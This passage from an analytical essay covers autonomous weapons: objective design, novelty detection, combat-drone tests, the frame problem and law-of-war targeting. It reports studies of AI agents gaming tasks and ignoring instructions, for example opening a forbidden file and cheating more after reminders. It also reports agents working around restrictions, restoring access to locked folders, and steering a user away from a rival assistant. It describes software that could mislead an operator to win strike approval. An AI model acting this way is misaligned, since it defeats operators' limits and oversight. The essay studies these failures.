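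A threshold alone can also favor striking without a second look. Suppose the score counts every radar destroyed as 10, whether or not it is a lawful target, and the weapon may strike only if it estimates at least a 95% chance that the target is lawful. Its estimate is 96%. If it strikes now, it scores 10. If it first takes a second look, which carries no penalty and settles whether the target is lawful, there is a 4% chance that it finds a protected object and may not strike, so the expected score falls to 9.6. The software will therefore strike without looking, although Article 57 requires attackers to take every feasible step to verify the target. A weapon would need a penalty for wrongful hits as well as the threshold. If a wrongful hit scores −L instead of 10, striking now is worth 9.6 − 0.04L and looking first is still worth 9.6, so looking first scores higher for any L above zero.

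Constraints are weakest when they are only sentences in a language model's instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicitly telling models not to exploit a specific feature of the task greatly reduced gaming but did not end it. Phan and colleagues got similar results by adding "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work, and one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more after the reminder. In another of their tests, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step. Outside such staged tests, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping when something blocked them.

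### Better objectives

Another reply is that designers should write a better objective function. They can usually find a term that discourages a failure they already know about. Adding L to the radar weapon's score changes its behaviour completely, and the trainers in Hamilton's story could have given points for obeying the operator.

A mathematical result casts doubt on whether this process ever finishes. A designer's score is a proxy for what people really want. The proxy is "unhackable" if a machine can never raise its expected score while doing worse by the real goal. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of reward hacking in coding agents, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost no proxy is unhackable, although a particular machine may never find the gap between its proxy and the real goal.

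More training on the same score may not help either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes text versions of small puzzle worlds in which the agent sees one score while the researchers keep a hidden one that includes safety. In several worlds, leading models did well on the visible score and failed on the hidden one. The researchers then trained smaller models further by reinforcement learning, and these settled on a strategy with a high visible score before they had found the safe one. In a world that tested whether an agent would accept interruption, the models earned good hidden scores by accident, because they had misunderstood the situation. Someone testing an autonomous weapon could likewise conclude that it is obedient when it has misunderstood what is happening.

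However carefully designers write a weapon's objective, they cannot include a term for a hospital they never thought of, just as they cannot store a plan for one. Without that term, the weapon will treat a hospital courtyard with a radar in it like any other place with a radar. Designers could add a large general penalty for acting under doubt, but like a general instruction to break off, it works only if the weapon first detects the doubt.

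Designers can also give the weapon fewer options. Limiting a drone to stored plans prevents it from discovering that destroying a tower raises its score, but also from finding a way to fly around the hospital, because both require composing new plans.

Requiring a human "go" for every strike rules out the tower and keeps most of that freedom, but it also makes the operator's approval part of the weapon's objective. If the planning software controls the camera and earns points for approved strikes, it will score higher by sending pictures that show the radar without the hospital. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a similar test, in which an AI email assistant could tell its user to ignore a message recommending a better assistant. The operator or a separate program should therefore control a weapon's camera.

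## How machines perform in situations they were not prepared for

A penalty for acting under uncertainty helps only if the weapon can detect unusual situations. Engineers train and test a weapon in one set of situations, and its user then uses it in another. Engineers call this difference distribution shift.

The shift can take two forms. Sometimes the sensor readings are new, as when an enemy fields a radar whose pulses nobody has recorded. Sometimes the readings are familiar, but P(w | s), the probability of a state of the world w given the readings s, has changed. The radar in the hospital courtyard is an example of the second form. Its pulses match the recordings perfectly, but the designers may have recorded such pulses only at isolated military sites.

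To cope with a new situation, a machine must notice that it is new, act safely in it and still achieve its goal. A machine may be able to do one of these without the others. If a radar-seeking weapon strikes a radar in a hospital courtyard without detecting the hospital, it achieves its goal but fails to recognize the new situation or act safely. A weapon that flew home at every unusual reading would be safe but would rarely complete its mission.

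### How a machine detects novelty

Many classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes. The network computes a raw score z for each class, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j)

Suppose the list consists of air-defence radar, ship's radar and weather radar, and a signal gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The formula then gives a 94% probability of an air-defence radar. The signal might really come from a bird-tracking radar at an airport, but the list has no entry for "something else", so the probabilities of the three classes must add up to 100%. An unfamiliar signal can also produce unusually large scores. If they were 8, 2 and 0, the probability would rise to 99.7%, though the signal would be no more likely to come from an air-defence radar. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025)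 gives a similar example from medicine, in which a system labels a new disease in an image as one of the diseases it knows.

A novelty detector is an extra check for inputs unlike the training examples. *Open-world continual learning* also calls this out-of-distribution detection. The simplest kind raises an alarm when the highest class probability is low, so it would miss the bird radar. Another kind measures how far an input is from the training examples. A third predicts what the sensors should register next and raises an alarm when the prediction fails.

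Every detector of new situations needs a threshold, and a low one produces false alarms. If one encounter in a hundred is new, and a detector flags 80% of new encounters and 5% of ordinary ones, only about one alarm in seven is correct. A commander whose weapons keep returning to base because of false alarms will want a higher threshold, but the detector will then miss more of the new encounters.

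Detectors have the most trouble when familiar readings have a new meaning. A decoy that transmits the right pulses is designed to create this situation.

### DARPA's hidden novelties

The most systematic experiments come from SAIL-ON, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023. DARPA started it because, according to its *SAIL-ON* page, AI systems that excel at games with rigid rules adapt poorly to the changing conditions that troops face. According to Holder and colleagues, one of whom worked at DARPA, ten teams built agents and six other teams tested them. The testers kept their novelties secret from the builders so that the builders could not prepare for them.

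In a trial, an agent worked through a series of similar tasks, such as games of Monopoly, Minecraft or Angry Birds. At some point, the testers made an unannounced change to the objects, opponents, relationships, goals or environment, and it stayed in place for the rest of the series. In a chess version, for example, captured pieces might return to the board after a delay. Agents had to react immediately. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), which describes the Monopoly and poker simulator, says that they could not go offline to retrain.

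The testers scored detection and performance separately. A detection counted only if the agent raised no alarm before the change. One performance measure was the agent's results after the change divided by an ordinary agent's results before it, so a score of 1 meant the agent did as well in the changed game as an ordinary agent did in the unchanged one.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report the results of the agent that did best on most measures in one Monopoly evaluation. Each trial had 100 games against three ordinary opponents. These are its results on the hardest version of each kind of change:

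| Change | Trials with correct detection | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| New kinds of objects or actions | 48% | 29% |
| Changed values, such as rents | 75% | 62% |
| Rearranged board or colour groups | 32% | 82% |

The agent did best when the board was rearranged, the change it detected least often. It looked only one step ahead and recalculated the value of its position from the current state of the board, so it could benefit from the new arrangement without detecting the change. It detected new kinds of objects in nearly half of the trials but still lost most games, while a rival agent won 43%.

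Holder and colleagues likewise conclude from the whole programme that performance did not depend directly on accurate detection, and that some agents coped because their methods did not rely on the detail that had changed. This is useful in Monopoly but less reassuring in a weapon, because a method of attacking a radar that ignores its surroundings will work just as well when the radar is in a hospital courtyard. A weapon can therefore score highly for achieving its goal even though it failed to notice something that should have stopped the attack.

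The agent also had time to learn. For instance, it kept a running estimate of the dice and updated it after each roll. If a die starts showing six one time in three instead of one in six, it takes about 36 rolls, on average, before the evidence favours a loaded die by 20 to 1. A weapon that may strike only once has no such series to learn from. Looking again may not help either, because in purely perceptual tasks the agents needed someone to give them correct labels, and a drone flying over a courtyard has no one to do that.

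*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a military simulation, commissioned by DARPA, in which a fighter jet must destroy an ammunition store defended by two missile launchers. If the missiles' range increases, an agent that does not recognise the change keeps sending aircraft to be shot down. The proposed ranges average 50, 55 and 60 km for the easy, medium and hard versions. Other planned surprises include a decoy launcher, a faulty sensor that sends false data, and a launcher that has moved closer to a no-fire zone.

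The scoring gives 1 for destroying the store, 0.5 for aborting and 0 for failure. An agent maximising its average score would abort only if its chance of success fell below one half. The listed measures include friendly casualties but not civilian ones, so an agent could get full marks while harming people in a nearby town. Giving any credit for aborting still improves on most tests of AI, which treat stopping as failure.

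The Monopoly results are five years old, and much more capable systems now exist. The distinction between the three abilities still applies to these systems, and it is still useful to hide the surprise from their designers. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) again found that agents' robustness varied widely with the kind of change, in games such as poker with newly restricted actions.

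### Air combat

In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator at the end of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. The program had exact information about its opponent's position, the only weapons were guns, and no other aircraft were present. In 2022 and 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, including in dogfights against a crewed F-16. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so they did much of the adaptation themselves, on the ground between flights.

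Recent tests have replaced some of the perfect information with data from real sensors. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts during eight flights in April 2026. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that the aircraft's AI agent used live infrared data to manoeuvre against a T-38 training jet. An agent that has learned from clean simulated data may fail on the noise of a real sensor, which is a form of distribution shift. But the tests used one known kind of target over a test range, and the count of completed intercepts does not show how many attempts failed. A parallel programme tested safety rules intended to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

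The US Air Force is also buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. One of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, began flight tests in October 2025 and fired its first air-to-air missile in July 2026, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The target existed only as data. In Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), an Anduril executive said that the company's software took in a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired.

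That was not an autonomous attack under the ICRC's definition, because a person selected the target. The U.S. Air Force release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons". In the same release, a general says they can carry out the steps of using a weapon autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true, but the general's does not specify how wide those parameters may become.

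Later tests followed the same pattern. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that an F-22 took tactical control of a YFQ-44A in flight in October 2026. General Atomics' YFQ-42A then fired its first missile, also at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). Earlier that year, the Air Force had grounded the YFQ-42A for a month after one crashed. Australia's MQ-28 had a harder physical task in December 2025, when it hit a fighter-class target drone with a missile. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) mentions a similar Turkish test.

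These tests provide good evidence that software can fly a combat aircraft, follow a target and complete a launch, but little evidence about whether it can recognise that a target has become unlawful. A dogfight has a clear aim and an opponent who is trying to win, and a test range has no stray airliners or crews trying to surrender. The Air Force nevertheless ordered both American types into production in June 2026, and Rogoway reports that it wants at least 500 by 2032.

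### Weapons in service

Armed forces have long prevented distribution shift by controlling the conditions in which autonomous weapons operate. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, according to the ICRC, and some users put up barriers to keep civilians out. A good safety record under those conditions is evidence that the barriers and supervision work, but it does not show that a drone searching a hundred square kilometres would be safe.

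The best records of such failures come from official investigations. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after its software classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew made the final decision to fire, but had very little time to question the classification.

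There is much less evidence about autonomous target selection in recent wars. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had selected and killed a target by itself, though people often cite the case as the first autonomous killing.

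In Ukraine, the most common reason for adding autonomy has been jamming. Small attack drones usually depend on a video link, which electronic interference can cut in the last few hundred metres. Developers therefore added software that lets the operator lock on to a target and then steers the drone the rest of the way. A 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the share of drones that reach their targets at 10–20% without this software and 70–80% with it. Such figures rely heavily on developers and Ukrainian forces, who have reasons to present the technology well. They also don't measure whether a drone can choose a target correctly, because a person chose the targets.

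Jamming can also ruin a weapon that worked well at first. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, told the US Congress in 2024 that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6% of the time six weeks later. The shells were the same, but Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Excalibur is not an autonomous weapon, since people choose its aim point, but its decline shows how quickly an enemy can make test results obsolete.

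If jamming cuts the link to the radar weapon, the commander can no longer call off the strike. False satellite signals, known as spoofing, can make the weapon miscalculate its position and leave the search area while its software still places it inside. A hard constraint on position depends on an accurate position estimate, so a weapon with no second means of navigation could break the constraint without detecting the error.

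Decoys can make a weapon misclassify its target. In 2022, Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. People chose those targets from drone pictures, so decoys can fool humans too. But a person who hears about the mistake can grow suspicious, whereas a hundred drones with the same frozen neural network will all make the same mistake. The enemy can also stop transmitting, so that a weapon that homes in on radar pulses loses its target. Chadwick and colleagues list Serbian missile crews' unexpected control of their radar emissions among the surprises NATO met over Kosovo in 1999.

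Battlefield reports can establish that a weapon exists and sometimes works, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it goes wrong. Armies at war rarely publish how often their weapons fail, and a destroyed drone leaves little evidence for investigators. Footage of successful strikes is plentiful because the attackers release it.

### General-purpose agents

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested AI agents built on language models in unfamiliar situations under much better controlled conditions. They started with software tasks that an agent could complete. They identified what its solution relied on, such as permission to write to a particular folder, and changed that one thing without telling the agent. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and a strong model could find a new one. Seven models then tried 345 pairs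 of original and changed tasks.

After the changes, average success fell from 84% to 53% on the first set of tasks, from 64% to 38% on the second and from 56% to 40% on the third. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always do better on the changed ones. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini scored 94.5% and Kimi-2.6 scored 92.7% before the changes, but afterwards GPT-5.4-mini scored 61.9% and Kimi-2.6 scored 74.7%. When the researchers described the change in the instructions, the models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, which suggests that most of the difficulty lay in working out what had changed.

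The agents did not always change their strategy after noticing that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed, like the simulated commander who keeps sending aircraft into longer-range missiles.

Training on changed tasks helped. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a small model called Qwen3-8B solved 57% of the original tasks in the first set but only 11% of the changed ones. When half of its training tasks contained surprises, it solved 28–29% of the changed tasks. A version that also practised labelling each action during this training, as inspecting, diagnosing, revising and so on, solved 38%. This is encouraging for weapon designers, who can train systems on many kinds of surprise, but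 they still have to anticipate those kinds.

Every changed task in the tests by Singh and colleagues had a solution, so giving up was never the right answer. The agents that adapted best were those that carried on longest. Singh and colleagues count it as a success when an agent restores write access to a folder that has become read-only. If an administrator had locked the folder on purpose, the same action would breach a limit she had set. A weapon that treated a blocked strike as an obstacle to get around would also be adapting in this sense. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by taking harmful actions or breaking constraints, and that their success rates do not measure this.

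The newest models do far better on another test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, abstract games without instructions in which the player must discover the rules and the goal. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier models often mistook a new game for a familiar one. This error resembles a classifier assigning a new radar to a known class. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%.

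ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels. It turned the games into compact sets of rules and used them to plan. But the software around a model can matter as much as the model. At the same reasoning effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 55% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

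Machines can now work out some unfamiliar situations. But in ARC-AGI-3 it is clear from the start that the game is new, the player can explore by making mistakes, and the rules are fixed, so no opponent can change them to defeat it. The commander's weapon gets no warning that its situation is new, and its first mistake may kill people. Models of this kind also normally run in data centres, which a drone cannot contact when its communications are jammed. The hidden changes that Singh and colleagues used in their tests are closer to the weapon's problem, but the models they tested were older than GPT-6, and current ones would probably do better.

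### The levels reached so far

The weapons known to be in service adapt by correcting their path (level 1) and selecting among stored responses (level 2). Lock-on steering in Ukraine is at level 1, though it is valuable against jamming. The X-62A's agents worked out manoeuvres that nobody had written, so flight tests have reached level 3 for movement. General-purpose agents have composed whole plans in software. Secret programmes may have gone further.

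The clearest examples of level 4, learning in the field, come from games. Even there the label is debatable, because the Monopoly agent updated its estimates of rents and dice but always applied the same formula to them. Level 5 behaviour has occurred outside weapons, in the AI agents that Anthropic found working around restrictions. Weapon designers have no obvious reason to want this behaviour, but a weapon could develop it by accident.

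## Can a weapon tell which information matters?

A camera that records a hospital and a white cloth will also record parked cars and a dog, and the weapon's software has to pick out what matters. It can't check every fact, because there are far too many, so it has to ignore most of them without examining them first. Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem, although the term originally had a narrower meaning.

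### The frame problem

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted computers to prove in formal logic that a plan would work. In one of their examples, a person looks up a phone number and dials it. The proof failed until they added a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after opening the phone book. A designer might have to write one such statement for each combination of action and property, so 50 actions and 1,000 properties could require 50,000 statements.

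The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this narrow, logical problem as more or less solved. Researchers developed logics with a default rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does.

McCarthy and Hayes also noticed that the call could fail for many reasons. Someone might have torn out the page, the phone system might be down, or the other person might have fallen ill. McCarthy later called this the qualification problem. He and Hayes suggested letting the program conclude that the call would "normally" succeed unless it had information about a particular obstacle.

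Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the broad problem of relevance as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can respond to whatever is relevant in a particular context. Dennett (1984), in *Cognitive Wheels*, illustrated it with three imaginary robots. Each must rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb, and the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out and the bomb destroys it, because it did not work out that the bomb would come too. The designers make the next robot deduce the side effects of its actions, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They teach the last robot to label side effects as relevant or irrelevant, and it is still outside the room, labelling thousands of irrelevant ones, when the bomb explodes.

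Accurate probabilities would not have saved the robots. Dennett supposes that a robot has the right probability for every effect of its action, including 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon. Its program would still have to find that number among all the others. The expected-value calculation also leaves this problem unsolved, because it adds up results over a list of possible states and outcomes that someone or something must first draw up.

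A fact is relevant to a choice if learning it could change which action has the highest expected value. By this test, the presence of patients is relevant and the colour of the radar truck is not. But to apply the test, a program must calculate the values with and without each fact, so it has to examine even the facts it should ignore. Facts also matter in combination. A white sheet on a hospital's washing line means little, but a radar crew holding one may be surrendering. The program therefore can't just test facts one at a time, and thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations.

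The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any fact could, in principle, turn out to be relevant. Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued that a program must recognise the context to know what is relevant, but can recognise the context only from features it has already picked out as relevant. Over the courtyard, the software would have to check the crew's hands to recognise a surrender, but it would need some hint of a surrender before it checked them.

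A common reply is that people overlook things too. Dennett says that people face the broad problem as well as AI, and suggests that they manage partly by checking their progress often. Fodor answered that human fallibility does not explain where a designer should draw the line between facts to consider and facts to ignore. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complains that philosophers' objections to computer models of the mind are only superficially connected to the original puzzle. He may be right about the history, but a weapon designer has to solve the broad problem whether or not it is called the frame problem.

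Neural networks avoid part of the problem of telling which information matters, because they don't need a list of what to ignore. Training adjusts a network until most details of an image barely affect its output. Which details it ignores depends on the training examples, however. If no training image showed a radar near a hospital, nothing in the training would have kept the network from ignoring hospitals.

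### Cues in the courtyard

Several things that the weapon's sensors might register have more than one meaning.

| Cue | Possible meanings | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| White cloth | Surrender, a wish to negotiate, laundry, a trick | Whether the people holding it have put down their weapons |
| Radar still transmitting | The crew are still fighting, or they left it switched on | Whether anyone is at the controls |
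| Man lying beside the truck | Wounded, asleep, taking cover | Whether he moves, and what he is holding |
| Ambulances at the door | A working hospital, a car park, a disguise | Whether staff are carrying patients in |

The radar signal that matches the target profile is also evidence about whether the crew's surrender is genuine. A transmitting radar may be guiding missiles towards aircraft, and Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people who surrender only if they abstain from hostile acts. But a frightened crew may have run outside without switching the radar off.

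None of the cues is enough on its own, and the enemy can fake most of them. If a weapon spares every radar with a white cloth beside it, the enemy has a reason to hang one beside all its radars. Article 37 prohibits pretending to surrender in order to attack, which is a form of perfidy, but the prohibition doesn't help software recognise a false surrender.

### The argument against targeting people

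Critics of autonomous weapons often rely on some version of this argument:

1. Whether an attacker may lawfully target someone depends on context, and nobody can list in advance every feature of the context that might matter.
2. A target profile fixes in advance which features count.
3. So a target profile cannot reliably track whether an attacker may lawfully target someone.

The second premise resembles Dennett's point about AI programs that stored stereotypes of situations, called frames or scripts. He described the stereotypes as an attempt to solve in advance the relevance problems a machine was likely to meet. The programs worked when the world matched the stereotypes, but otherwise behaved like insects that keep repeating a useless routine. The engineers who wrote the radar weapon's profile likewise decided in advance that only the pulses mattered.

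The ICRC makes the argument about attacks on people. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, wave incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy to get medical help. Someone putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like someone about to shoulder it and shoot. Motives can also matter. Two civilians stealing weapons from a military base might look identical on video, but one who plans to sell them remains protected, whereas one who steals them to help the enemy is taking part in the fighting and becomes a lawful target while doing so.

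The commander cannot assess the person's status either, because at activation she does not know whom the weapon will strike. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. It adds that using swarms that cannot recognise surrender or injury might amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

### Targets with a stable status

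The first premise is much weaker for warships, radars and other military equipment, whose status seldom changes between the weapon's activation and its strike. Such equipment is also easier to recognise. An enemy submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's, whereas a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed could easily match the trucks of fleeing civilians.

The radar is still a military objective when it is in the courtyard. The error is that the weapon ignores the people around the radar, some of whom are patients and some of whom may be surrendering. Choosing a target with a stable status reduces the number of facts that matter, but the lawfulness of the strike still depends on the surroundings. A commander can settle many of these facts in advance by sending the weapon only where there are no civilians, such as the open sea, so that the software has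 less to work out.

### How much must an attacker notice?

Nathan Wood thinks critics expect autonomous weapons to notice more than the law requires of anyone. Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, starts from the wording of Article 41, which protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The soldier must make the intention clear, and the attacker has no duty to guess what the soldier is thinking. Soldiers have recognised ways of surrendering, such as raising their hands after laying down their arms, and a pilot can signal surrender by waggling the aircraft's wings. Wood believes machines can recognise these signals reliably. He cites reports that South Korean sentry guns can demand surrender and recognise several signs of it.

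This answers critics who say that a machine would have to read minds. It is a weaker answer to the ICRC, which points out that there is no single agreed sign of surrender and that the same gesture can mean different things. A list of conventional signals would cover many cases, but the weapon would also have to detect whether the person is still fighting or trying to escape. The Korean guns also provide only limited evidence, since a fixed gun encounters far fewer situations than a drone flying over a town.

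The law protects wounded soldiers only if they cannot defend themselves, so one who keeps shooting remains a lawful target however badly he is hurt. It also forbids attacking anyone the attacker "should" recognise as out of action, and Wood argues that what an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the person in front of him, but a pilot flying past at high speed cannot, and the law does not require the pilot to recognise every wounded man below. Wood concludes that a weapon's sensors and its distance from the target help determine what its user must recognise, and that some poorly equipped weapons may be lawful for some missions.

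An army should not be able to reduce its duties by buying worse cameras. Wood agrees that technical limitations are no excuse, and says they determine where a commander may use the weapon. That seems right, and makes his position less permissive than it first appears. The view from a drone hovering thirty metres above a trench is closer to the infantryman's than to the pilot's. If a person watching the drone's video would have recognised the wounded man, it is hard to defend sending it with software that discards everything except the shape of a uniform.

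Wood and the ICRC also partly agree about denying quarter. Wood accepts in a footnote that autonomous weapons will arguably need at least a minimal way to recognise people who are out of action. Otherwise, they would have to be used only where the problem cannot arise, such as in a single strike that leaves no chance of hitting the wounded again.

They differ more sharply over one of his hypothetical cases. An enemy command centre contains soldiers and between five and ten civilian staff. A bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Suppose the bomb would be lawful despite the expected harm to civilians. Wood argues that the drone must then be lawful too, since the commander would direct either weapon at the command centre and the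 drone would kill fewer people.

The disagreement is mainly about what counts as an attack. Wood treats the whole operation as one attack on the command centre, in which the civilian deaths are incidental. The ICRC regards each instance of selecting and engaging a particular person or object as an attack. On that view, when the drone shoots a cleaner holding a broom, the commander's attack has a civilian as its object. Wood's argument is stronger on numbers, but it also requires calling the cleaner's death incidental even though the weapon selected her. If an officer ordered soldiers to shoot everyone in the building who was holding a long object, it would seem wrong to call the same death incidental.

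### Civilians who fight, and the rule on doubt

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Firing at soldiers clearly counts, but Wood notes that keeping lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to combat units and planting bombs can count too. A camera may show someone on a roof with a phone but not whether they are directing mortar fire.

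Article 50(1) requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. Article 52(3) requires a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, but not for a military radar. The ICRC says that attackers must assess whether the indicators are enough to justify an attack in the circumstances.

Wood uses the presumption of civilian status to defend autonomous weapons. In many civil wars, soldiers can't tell fighters from civilians by appearance either, so they must hold their fire until someone takes part in the fighting. A cautious weapon could do the same, treating everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence otherwise, such as a person aiming a rifle at friendly troops. It would miss a lookout or a man planting a bomb, which would be a military disadvantage but would not violate the law of war.

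This reply is good because the weapon no longer needs a complete list of the ways a person can be protected. It needs only a few signs that someone is a lawful target, and it can hold fire in every other case. Even if a profile cannot match legal status exactly, almost all of its errors might be failures to attack lawful targets rather than attacks on protected people.

A rule that treats anyone firing a rifle near soldiers as a fighter still has exceptions, as McCarthy and Hayes's phone call example does. Such a person is normally taking part in the fighting, but he might be a farmer driving off looters. The rule probably has fewer exceptions than one that treats anyone carrying a rifle as a fighter, especially where many civilians are armed. The situation can also change during the attack, since a man may fire, then drop his rifle and raise his hands while the drone is diving.

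The presumption also doesn't help when the software's output indicates no doubt. For instance, a network that has learned to ignore bandages may misclassify a wounded man with a confidence score close to certainty.

### Language and vision models

The second premise describes weapons with fixed profiles much better than it does a vision-language model, an AI that takes both images and text as input. A commander could instruct such a model to strike air-defence radars unless people nearby are surrendering or a hospital is within range of the blast. Nobody would have to list every gesture of surrender or every kind of hospital building.

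These models handle open-ended scenes far better than older systems. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared them with CLIP, an earlier program that matches images to captions. On one dataset, GPT-4o scored between 58% and 63%, depending on the form of the test, while CLIP scored between 5% and 11%. *VLURes* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on tasks involving images and long texts, including one on "unrelatedness". GPT-4o scored 90.8% overall, 6.7% behind people. All these models are now old, and current ones are much stronger.

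Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, directly tested whether language models can tell which information is relevant. The models had to guide a visitor to a library and say which of ten facts about the city mattered, including flowering mimosas, children playing and an apartment building that might collapse. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, while the smallest models, with about one billion parameters, averaged 10 or less. The evidence is thin because Oka used a single scenario and had another language model, GPT-4o, mark the answers. The task was also easier than the one a weapon would face, because the question listed the facts and told the models to sort them.

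Language models still have some of the older difficulties. *ProRAC* (2025) reports that they sometimes lose track of the state of objects, overlook the indirect effects of actions or disregard conditions stated in their instructions. It connects these errors to the frame problem and related problems. Dennett's first robot was destroyed because it overlooked an indirect effect of its action.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Some involved human shields or, as with the radar in the courtyard, military targets beside protected buildings. The best closed models generally complied with the law, but small models that can run on military devices broke it in up to nearly 70% of cases. Making models reason explicitly before answering reduced violations. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed information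 or compressed the models to fit weaker hardware. The weakness of small and compressed models is a problem for drones that must carry their own computers, although small models are improving.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three models in charge of forces in 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. These results may look worse than those of the best models in WARBENCH partly because WARBENCH builds its legal scenarios around a dilemma, while a longer simulation gives a model more chances to overlook the law. In both tests, the models worked from descriptions written by someone else, whereas a drone's camera also captures details that may not matter, such as a dog or parked cars.

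Irrelevant details can mislead models even in simple tasks. In 2024, Apple researchers added irrelevant remarks to school maths problems. In a problem about counting kiwis, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Accuracy on the altered problems fell by up to 65%. Deceptive details can do more damage. In 2021, OpenAI researchers labelled an apple "iPod", and CLIP classified it as an iPod. Current models probably make both mistakes less often, but an enemy will look for tricks that still work.

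A model may also base its answer on what usually goes together rather than on the image. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, point out that a model can do well on most tests this way because the scenes conform to common sense. They built a test from pairs of images and texts that violate expectations. A military example of such a scene would be an air-defence radar among parked ambulances.

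*A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) tested whether five open models used the images when answering questions about battlefield first aid. When the images were replaced with ones showing a different treatment, four models gave the original answer in only 4% to 14% of cases, so they had been using the images. Phi-3.5-Vision, which had been right 67% of the time, still gave the original answer 33% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so it was apparently relying partly on the wording of the question. For questions based on several frames, showing only the first frame reduced the accuracy of four models by 8 to 13 percentage points, which suggests that a weapon should watch a possible casualty for a while before classifying him. A model that can recognise first aid may still be unable to judge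 whether a wounded soldier can defend himself.

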